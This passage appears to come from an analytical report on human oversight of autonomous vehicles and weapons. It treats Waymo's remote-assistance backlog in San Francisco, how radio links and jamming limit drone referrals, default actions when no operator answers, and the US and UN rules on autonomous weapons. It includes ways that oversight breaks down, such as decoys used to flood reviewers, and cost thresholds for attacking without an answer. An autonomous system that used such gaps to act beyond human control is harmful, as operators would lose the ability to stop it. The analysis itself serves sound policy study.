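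But the number of crossings alone doesn't explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had led to a request and each request had taken 30 seconds, about five agents could have handled them over the 11 hours. Even if half of the requests had come within one hour, 29 agents would have been enough. If each request had taken two minutes, perhaps because agents had to study a jammed junction, that hour would have required 117 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor the time agents spent on them.

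Smith suggests several other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have lost contact with the agents or rejected their advice. The company may also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman likewise saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

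The backlog did more harm because a car that asked for confirmation at a dark signal stood still by default until an agent answered, as under management by consent. This limits the number of new requests, as in the earlier model of drones that stop and wait, but a waiting car can block a junction. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may also have needed help. The agents might then have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each request as independent.

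Smith also questions whether such a stop is safe enough. A driverless car that can't continue should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, a car has arguably failed to reach it if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

### Waiting on the telephone

No regulator has published how long the cars waited for an agent. The best measurements come from a second queue, the telephone line on which emergency services ask Waymo to move a car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called this line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one took 53 minutes.

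A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street near a fire, and a dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold ten minutes later. While the dispatcher waited, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about what appears to be the same car, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Few callers can bypass the queue this way.

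SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides did not clear the streets immediately. The count is probably too low because city staff put their normal duties before paperwork.

Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same line during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

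On 9 January, Waymo refused to give the regulator the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, Waymo still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

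### One answer for a whole district

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, so an earlier response could have kept many cars out of the jam.

Staff can now also mark a district as having a power cut. The cars then have an explanation for the dark signals and request confirmation less often. One human decision replaces hundreds of separate reviews, as in the earlier example of 50 cameras in fog. This is better than raising the referral threshold when agents are busy, because the new information makes the cars' own decisions more reliable. The cars must still predict on their own whether other drivers will yield.

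Waymo told the city hearing that it had also created a system for prioritizing problems and increased training for the staff who answer the emergency line. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a company representative admitted that Waymo "did not perform well" on that line in December and said the line would now stay open during large events.

These changes did not prevent further jams. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. Marking a district as having a power cut helps with dark signals, but a holiday crowd may lead to quite different referrals to operators.

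In April 2026, California adopted rules that require driverless-car companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also let officials order driverless cars out of an area electronically. The 30-second limit covers only those calls, so a car could still wait much longer for an agent.

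### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they staff remote assistance, how often people intervene and how long the cars wait. The table combines their letters with his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which includes answers to follow-up questions. The delay is the time in milliseconds (ms) that a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent.

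| Company | Staffing | Delay on the link | Fallback described in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Number not given, 12-hour shifts | Not given | Safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | None |
| Motional | Number not given, one site | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Controlled stop, then staff on site if needed |
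| Nuro | Number not given | 200 ms | Safe state if the connection fails |
| Tesla | Number not given, two sites | Not given | None |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, four sites | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Number not given, several sites | At worst 333 ms | Pulls over |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Motional's letter comes closest, but it gives only the proportions of different types of cases. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That shows progress with one kind of problem, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

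Markey's office criticises the delays on the link between cars and remote staff, and the lack of a common standard for them. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour. When staff advise a stationary car, time in the queue matters far more than delay on the link, since a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as Waymo's 250 ms delay to its agents abroad.

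Markey had also asked how long a person takes to respond, on average and at worst. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, so readers can learn little from it about a day like 20 December.

Zoox's letter describes the most direct protection against overload. The company monitors how busy its agents are, and can call in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. Zoox does not say at what load it takes these steps, which matters because a company that waits until its agents are overwhelmed would still have to get its cars off the streets.

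### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, although the bus had flashing red lights and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

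The office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can use its sensors to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but checking an agent's answer is much harder when the car requested help because its sensor data were unclear. Given the agent's location, the longer delay to Waymo's overseas centres is unlikely to explain the error, but the investigation has not yet determined the cause.

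The car had correctly stopped, and the referral made the outcome worse. For questions like this, Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moves. If each agent wrongly answered no in 2% of such cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04%. The second review would add work and some delay, but waiting another minute behind a school bus does little harm.

### What carries over to military fleets

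Drones and other military platforms can face similar surges. Jamming could disturb the navigation of every drone in an area at once, and a new camouflage could confuse all the drones that use the same classifier. Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which works for ordinary demand but doesn't cover a surge. A military unit that staffed for the average number of referrals in training would have the same problem. The unit could adopt Waymo's alarm for sudden increases and its method of answering once for a whole district.

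Standing still while waiting is a harder default for drones than for robotaxis. A stopped car may block an ambulance, but it can wait for hours. A small drone drains its battery as it circles and may lose its target. Waymo could also suspend its service within an hour of the surge, but a commander may need the drones most during a surge.

Axios reports that the power cut also disrupted the city's mobile networks, but nobody was trying to keep them down. An enemy would try to break the link, and might also create referrals on purpose. If cheap decoys reliably trigger referrals, an attacker could put out hundreds shortly before attacking. Giving one answer for the whole area would then be dangerous, because an operator who marked all such objects as decoys would also dismiss the real vehicles among them.

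## Radio links as a limit on referral

A referral can fail before anyone sees it, because the drone has to send its image over a radio link that may be out of range, full or jammed (deliberately disrupted by other signals). The operator then sees no new case, just as when there is nothing to review. This would have happened with anything doubtful that the vehicles at Fort Campbell found inside buildings.

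### How long an image takes to send

Engineers measure link capacity in megabits per second (Mbit/s), and one megabyte (MB) is eight megabits. In this example, a group of drones shares a 10 Mbit/s link, and compressed video needs 4 Mbit/s. These figures are assumptions, as are the sizes of the text and the still image. The size of the cropped image is close to what Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured for drones searching for missing people.

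| What each drone sends | Size | One drone | 100 drones at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 500 bytes | Under a millisecond | 0.04 seconds |
| One cropped image | 0.01 MB | 0.008 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Full still image | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Ten-second clip | 5 MB | 4 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Continuous video | 4 Mbit/s | 40% of the link | 40 times the link's capacity |

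The last column shows when the last message arrives. If the link sends the 100 stills one after another, they arrive after about 40 seconds on average. If it divides its capacity equally among the drones, all the stills arrive after about 80 seconds, which doubles the average delay. The link can't carry even three continuous video streams, let alone one from each of the 100 drones.

Interference makes these times longer, because a radio sends data in small packets and has to resend any that don't arrive. If half the packets fail, the drone sends each one twice on average, and the link carries only 5 Mbit/s of useful data.

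Distance adds a separate delay, because radio signals travel at the speed of light. A signal takes 0.24 seconds to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres high, and return to the ground, so a question and its answer take almost half a second. With a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, the same trip takes only about four milliseconds, although processing and ground networks add more. As with the robotaxis, these delays hardly matter compared with the time a referral spends waiting.

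### A queue in front of the human queue

Cases wait twice, once on the drones for a turn on the link and once in the control room for a reviewer. If the link carries C megabits per second, each case takes up b megabits, and k reviewers need s seconds per case, the number of cases answered per second can't exceed the smaller of

C / b and k / s

Suppose that interference has reduced the link to 2 Mbit/s and that each case comes with a ten-second clip of 40 megabits. The link can then carry three cases a minute. One reviewer who needs 30 seconds per case can finish two a minute, and two reviewers can finish four, so adding a third would not increase the number of cases reviewed.

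Extra reviewers are of little use even before the link is completely full. With the same random arrivals and varying task times as in the earlier queueing model, the mean time from flag to answer is the sum of the times in the two queues:

T = 1 / (μ_L − λ) + 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ_L is the rate at which the link can pass cases, and λ and μ are the arrival and review rates as before. The 30 platforms in the earlier example produce 1.5 cases a minute. If the link can pass three a minute, an answer takes two minutes and 40 seconds, of which only 40 seconds are due to the link.

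| Situation | Time on the link | Time with reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link passes 3 cases a minute | 40 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Link passes 1.6 cases a minute | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Same link, second reviewer | 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 10 minutes 35 seconds |
| Same link, clips half as long | 35 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes 35 seconds |

When the link weakens and can carry only 1.6 cases a minute, adding a second reviewer shortens the delay by less than a minute and a half, while halving the length of the clips shortens it by more than nine minutes. If all clips were the same length, the wait for the link would be about half as long, but halving their length would still help far more than adding a reviewer.

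Cases can pile up on the drones while the reviewers' queue looks normal, so a manager who watches only that queue could miss the backlog. Reviewers also can't put the most urgent case first if it hasn't reached them. The drones would have to set the order themselves, or first send a line of text about each case so that someone on the ground can choose which images to request.

### How often links fail in Ukraine

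*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives statistics from a former Slovak officer's six months with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers using live video shown in goggles. Enemy jamming caused 31% of the team's sorties to fail. Unannounced jamming by Ukrainian forces caused about 3% to fail, and interference from other drones at least another 3%.

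The rate for other units could be higher or lower. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly active, which increased the losses, but the figures leave out missions that the team declined because of interference. An FPV pilot needs the link until the drone is very close to its target, while a surveillance drone could send a still image in a brief gap between disruptions. The share of referrals that fail could therefore be well below 31%, even in the same area.

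As many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes had to wait up to half an hour for one before take-off. When a drone flew close to the ground, hills and buildings also blocked its signal to pilots who were up to ten kilometres away.

Newer figures come mainly from the units that do the jamming. ArmyInform's *More than 4,500 drones ‘grounded’ in a year* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian brigade stopped an average of about 12 Russian drones a day over the year, and 50 to 70 a day by January 2026. Another unit counted 696 in 19 days, or about 37 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. Both counts leave out the drones that got through, so neither is a failure rate. Ukraine's Ground Forces give a rate in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*, but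 they are describing their own success, and "aerial targets" may include more than drones.

A drone's video link seems to be weaker than its control link. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control signals has not crippled Ukraine's small drones, but that video remains an acute vulnerability for both sides. A drone might therefore be able to receive an operator's answer but not to send the image the operator needs in order to answer.

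The company that provides a link can also cut it. SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) judged that this was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supplies at long range. Ukraine depends on the same service. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes disruptions that threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

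### What cables and onboard guidance changed

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it that carries commands and video. Jamming can't break this connection, and each drone has its own line, so 100 drones don't have to share one link. Reviewers' capacity then becomes the limit on referrals again.

The share of drones that use cables differs greatly between forces. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes an estimate from January of at most 15% along the whole front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September cable drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only part of Ukraine's forces, so the difference between 15% and 70% doesn't measure growth along the whole front.

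Cable-guided drones had a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January, their spools weighed over a kilogram, and crews complained of shortages and defective drones. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Jajcay mentions that a drone can tangle its cable if it circles or doubles back, which may be the most awkward limit for referrals. The drone therefore can't circle over a suspicious truck while it waits for an answer, although it can land beside a road and watch for hours.

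Onboard guidance lets a drone continue without a radio link. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI in Ukraine mostly did narrow jobs such as tracking a target or steering the final approach, especially where jamming disrupted communications, while people kept control over lethal decisions. A person has still judged the target if the pilot selects it before the link fails, but software that selects a target afterwards can't refer a doubtful case to anyone.

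Such guidance also weakens jamming as a defence. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming over Kyiv blocks Russian Shahed attack drones that depend on radio or satellite navigation, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. Both sides therefore have a reason to build weapons that don't need to refer decisions to an operator. These advantages may not last. An analyst told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that someone always develops a countermeasure.

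### What a smaller message leaves out

Sending less data is the easiest remedy for a limited radio link, and small messages are also more likely to arrive intact. Suppose each packet has a 1% chance of failing and the drone can't resend any. A one-packet text summary would arrive 99% of the time, and a ten-packet cropped image would arrive complete about 90% of the time. A full still image of 1,000 packets would almost never arrive complete.

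Cropping saves capacity only if the drone sends few crops. Venkat and Anjali's system sends the 16 most promising parts of each frame to a larger model on the ground. This takes 154 kilobytes per frame, or about 2.5 Mbit/s at two frames a second, so four drones would fill the 10 Mbit/s link. The software works on a scaled-down frame, and at that scale the 16 crops seem to contain more pixels than the whole frame. Venkat and Anjali note that they have not compared the crops with compressed full frames, which might need less data.

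Checking the same crops with the larger model on the ground raised the share of people detected from 44.9% to 53.7%. But the limit of 16 crops had already reduced the share of people who appeared among the candidates from 81% to 71%. No check on the ground could find the people this limit excluded, because the drone never sent those parts of the image.

Even this system would send a person far too much. It produced 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute per drone, though many would be repeat detections of the same object. *UAV-SwarmAgent* suggests combining neighbouring frames into one report so that the operator doesn't have to look through dozens of images. Combining them on the drone before sending would also reduce the data carried by the radio link.

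A smaller message can omit evidence of a decoy. In the earlier truck example, a full image might show that no tyre tracks lead to the truck, suggesting that it is a decoy. A tight crop would cut off the ground around it, and strong compression could blur the seams of an inflatable copy. A text summary such as "military truck, engine cold" contains only what the classifier detected. If the classifier labelled a decoy as a real truck, the summary repeats the mistake and gives the reviewer no independent evidence to correct it.

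A drone could send a summary and a crop first, and the full image only on request. With 100 drones, all the crops would arrive in 0.8 seconds, and full images of the ten most doubtful objects would take another eight seconds. Sending all 100 full images would take 80 seconds. But a reviewer will probably request the full image only when the crop looks suspicious, and a good decoy doesn't look suspicious. Requesting some full images at random would give the reviewer a chance to discover such decoys, though each image would take 0.8 seconds to send.

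### Relays, storage and closer reviewers

Drones can relay messages for each other. Nickerson and Skiena show how cars going through a tunnel could stay in contact if one car always remains near an entrance and relays messages for those inside. Jajcay mentions a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and amplifies the signal.

Relaying reduces capacity. If all the drones share one frequency, an image that passes through one relay is transmitted twice, so a 10 Mbit/s link carries only 5 Mbit/s, or about 3.3 Mbit/s with two relays. The relay drone also can't search elsewhere, and if it crashes, every drone beyond it loses contact. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the enemy can easily detect drones that relay for ground robots.

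Storing cases until the link returns takes little space, since 1,000 ten-second clips fill only 5 gigabytes. The main problem is the backlog. If 30 drones lose contact for 20 minutes and keep flagging at the usual rate, they store 30 clips. A link that passes three cases a minute needs 20 minutes to send these along with the new ones, but a single reviewer needs an hour to catch up. Here a second reviewer does help, cutting the hour to about 20 minutes. Late answers are still useful for a map of damaged buildings, but the truck will have left the road by then. A drone that crashes may also lose its stored cases.

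Moving the reviewer closer strengthens the signal, and in open terrain halving the distance makes it about four times as strong. But Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone 20 to 30 kilometres deep in which drones detect and attack anything that moves, and reviewers near the front may have to work inside it. Spreading reviewers out can also split a shared queue, which lengthens the wait for an answer. Ukraine's grouped cargo drones depend less on a link because the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

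### Why doubtful cases come from jammed areas

A drone is more likely to lose its radio link where it most needs an operator's help. An army protecting a missile launcher may hide it, put decoys nearby and jam the area, which makes the drone's images more confusing and also makes it harder for the drone to ask about them. Jamming can also create doubt directly by disrupting satellite navigation, because a drone that doesn't know exactly where it is can't easily check whether an operator has already identified a vehicle.

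Terrain can have the same effect without an enemy. Trees hide part of an object from the camera and can also block a satellite link. Flying lower might give a clearer view, but Jajcay's team tended to lose its signal at lower altitudes.

Suppose that a drone spends 20% of its time in a jammed area, where its link works 10% of the time, and the rest in areas where the link works 95% of the time. On average the link works 78% of the time. If the drone flags four times as many cases per minute in the jammed area, half of all its referrals come from there, and the share that gets through immediately is

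0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 95% = 52.5%

A planner who relied on the 78% average would expect about one referral in five to fail, but almost half would fail. The Ukrainian figures don't measure how strong this effect is in practice, because they count lost drones, not unanswered questions.

Over 90% of the cases that reach reviewers would come from the areas without jamming, where images are probably easier to judge. A commander who measured the classifier's accuracy on those cases would overestimate its accuracy in the jammed area, where it most often has to classify without a reviewer.

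## Rules and designs for what a platform does when no answer comes

An operator may fail to answer in time because the link is down, the queue is too long or they missed the flag. The platform then carries out its default action. In the earlier example of one operator with 30 platforms, a 60-second time-out would lead to the default action in 61% of cases.

### Five default actions

| Default action | Example | Main drawback |
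|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | An armed drone tracks the truck but does not attack | A real threat may escape or strike first |
| Circle or fly home | A surveillance drone waits above the road until its battery runs low | The drone does no other work and may lose the truck |
| Continue under an earlier approval | A munition flies on to a target that the operator selected before the link failed | The situation may have changed |
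| Pass the case to another operator | Software offers the case to a second person after 30 seconds | The second person may be just as busy |
| Engage under preset conditions | A ship's defences fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed | Nobody judges the object itself |

Designers can combine these actions, for example by offering a case to a second operator and holding fire if that person doesn't answer either. The handover has to come well before the deadline. With one operator and 30 platforms, 58% of cases are still unopened after 30 seconds, so a backup operator would be needed often rather than only in rare emergencies.

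The best default can also depend on why no answer has come. If the control room's software automatically confirms that a case has arrived, the platform can distinguish a busy operator from a broken link. Waiting longer may help if the operator is busy, but not if the link is broken, unless the platform can regain contact.

Many drones have no useful default behavior when they lose their link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper from a Washington think tank, reports that most of today's uncrewed systems crash or drift off course. Others continue with a task that was approved earlier. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that could pursue a selected target after losing its connection.

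The choice of default is only partly technical. Just Security also describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to attack. Nearly the same drone could attack without an operator's answer if its owner chose different settings and procedures.

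### Silence as refusal or permission

Silence counts as a refusal under management by consent and as permission under management by exception. With 30 platforms, 90 cases arrive per hour and the operator answers 35 of them within a minute, which leaves 55 to the default. If all the cases are possible targets and 20% are hostile, the 55 unanswered cases include 11 hostile objects and 44 harmless ones.

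Under the consent rule, platforms that get no answer hold fire and miss 11 threats. Under the exception rule, they attack all 55 objects, 44 of them wrongly. The operator's workload and answers are the same in both cases.

A shorter veto window lets even more cases go ahead by default. With a window of 30 seconds, the time operators had in the four-drone experiment, 78% of the cases from 30 platforms would go ahead before the operator finished reviewing them.

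### How likely a target must be hostile

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, C_wrong the cost of attacking a harmless object and C_miss the cost of missing a threat. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong. Attacking is therefore better only if

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

| Cost of a wrongful attack compared with a missed threat | Probability needed to attack |
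|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful attack as ten, the 55 unanswered cases add up to 11 units under consent and 440 under exception. The rule only compares harm, so an attack that satisfies it may still be unlawful.

A time-out adds no information about the object. In an earlier example, the drone referred any case in which its classification had more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the drone classifies a truck as hostile but still refers it, the probability that the truck is hostile is below 85%. When an attack requires a probability of at least 91%, the drone would still need new evidence after the time-out, such as a clearer image taken while it waited.

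The probability also depends on the share of vehicles on the road that are military. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If half of the vehicles on a road are military, 98% of those it labels as military will be military. If only one in ten is military, the figure falls to 84%. A default of attacking every vehicle with that label would therefore meet the 91% threshold on the first road but not on the second. It could also stop meeting the threshold on the first road if civilians began to flee along it.

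### A drone that can wait and a ship that can't

The formula assumes that a platform which holds fire loses its chance to stop the threat. Often an answer can still come later. If w is the probability that a correct answer arrives while it is still useful, the bar becomes

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + (1 − w) × C_miss)

If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for attacking without an answer is a 91% probability that the target is a threat. An 80% chance that a useful answer will arrive later raises that threshold to 98%.

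A reconnaissance drone can usually wait for an operator's answer because it does not have to attack anything. But waiting can cause harm, as it did when robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco.

A ship under attack has much less time. Suppose its radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the ship must fire before the missile comes within five kilometres. That leaves 50 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds per object can judge one missile in time, but if four arrive together, the second judgement comes after 60 seconds, which is too late. If the operator recognises the four as a single attack, he or she could approve fire against all of them at once. Against a missile three times as fast, the ship has about 17 seconds, too little for even one 30-second review.

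Missing a missile may instead be ten times as bad as firing at a harmless object, in which case the threshold for firing falls to a 9% probability that the object is a missile. This threshold is reasonable when a harmless object is likely to be a bird or a decoy. It would be terrible near an air route, because the object could be an airliner, like the one the *Vincennes* shot down.

Some defences therefore have automatic modes. Scharre (2023), who led the group that first drafted the American policy, writes in *NOTEWORTHY*, his commentary on it, that the US Navy's shipboard Aegis system and the Army's Patriot have modes with varying autonomy. Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

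The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.

A saturation attack sends many missiles at once to overwhelm the defence, so the exemption applies when supervision is hardest. The operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. With four missiles and 50 seconds, the operator could switch the system off but could not judge each target. The exemption is still understandable, because the ship would probably be hit if the system had to wait for four separate answers.

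Two rule changes in 2023 allowed supervised weapons to operate without people nearby. Scharre explains that the earlier rules required the weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand. The new rules allow a networked weapon to defend a base from somewhere else. They also exempt supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and not only against time-critical or saturation attacks. If the network fails, a distant operator may have no way to stop such a weapon.

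### What the American rules require when contact is lost

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person to approve every attack, although it is often thought to. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise explains that the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons that kill.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

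The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage new targets by themselves. People still cite this rule, but the 2023 version no longer contains it.

The omission may matter less than it seems. A weapon that is meant to choose a new target after losing its link doesn't fit the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. It has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs the senior review. The old rule prohibited this behavior, whereas designers can now ask for permission to build such a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new version did not radically alter the policy as a whole.

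Even the old rule covered only a failed link, not an operator with a working link and 20 cases waiting.

The current text comes closest to setting a default action in a rule that covers both kinds of weapon. They must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This amounts to management by consent, because a weapon that requests input and gets no answer may not continue.

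But the rule applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. An autonomous weapon that loses its link within the approved area and time can keep selecting targets. If there is doubt about a target, the weapon must refer the decision to an operator only if the commander has made a minimum level of certainty one of the limits.

The directive also does not treat holding fire as always the safe choice. It lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It calls for designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". In terms of the cost rule, the Pentagon counts missed threats as a harm, but the directive gives no figures for the harm from missed threats or unintended attacks.

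It also sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of weapons per operator. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone could report the disputed truck as military by default, and a weapon elsewhere could act on that report. CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would close part of this gap.

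### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The Pentagon could have issued an update without announcing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the public may not see that notice.

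The Pentagon is setting up a separate command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027. The milestones Vincent reports include guidance to the armed forces by 4 December and the nomination of a commander, but not a new directive. The forces could therefore reorganise around autonomous weapons before anyone outside the government knows whether the rules for a lost link have changed.

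The memorandum gives little indication of what an update would contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator with a long queue may be able to do this for any one platform but not for all of them at once.

### No common rule from the United Nations talks

International law has no specific rule either on what an autonomous weapon should do when no answer comes. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, September 2026) reported that US and Russian objections threatened agreement on a text that could lead to international rules.

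The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the result as minimal. For now, each state can decide whether its weapons attack or hold fire when no operator answers.

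### Whose judgement a default contains

In the example with 30 platforms, the default determines the outcome of 55 of the 90 cases that arrive each hour. If the operator wrongly judges 10% of the other 35, perfect training would correct three or four outcomes per hour, while changing the default would change 55. The person who wrote the default therefore has far more influence than the operator, although officials usually mean the operator when they speak of human judgement.

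Even at the recommended limit of 70% utilisation, the default would still decide more than half of the cases.

Defenders of such systems can reply that writing the conditions is itself human judgement. The American government takes this view. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement over the use of force means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

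There is a good case for deciding in advance, because the people writing the conditions can then take weeks, consult lawyers and test the result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute. But people also wrote Patriot's overly broad criteria for hostile missiles in advance, so extra time does not always prevent mistakes.

Judgements made in advance also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive counts a particular formation as a specific target group, but not a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security considers it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The commander approved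 an attack only on the formation that was spotted, but after 20 minutes a tank driving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres, an area of some 560 square kilometres.

The disagreement is mainly about whether deciding on a class of future cases counts as deciding on each one. Under the directive, it does for autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones. The reply seems right that a preset condition contains human judgement, but that judgement is the one made by the person who set the condition, so it isn't evidence that an operator reviewed the case.

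That person also needs to know how often the default will apply. An official might approve a default for ten platforms, where it would apply in 22% of cases. If the fleet later grows to 30 platforms with the same operator, it would apply in 61%. The directive requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but it does not list changes in the number of weapons per operator.
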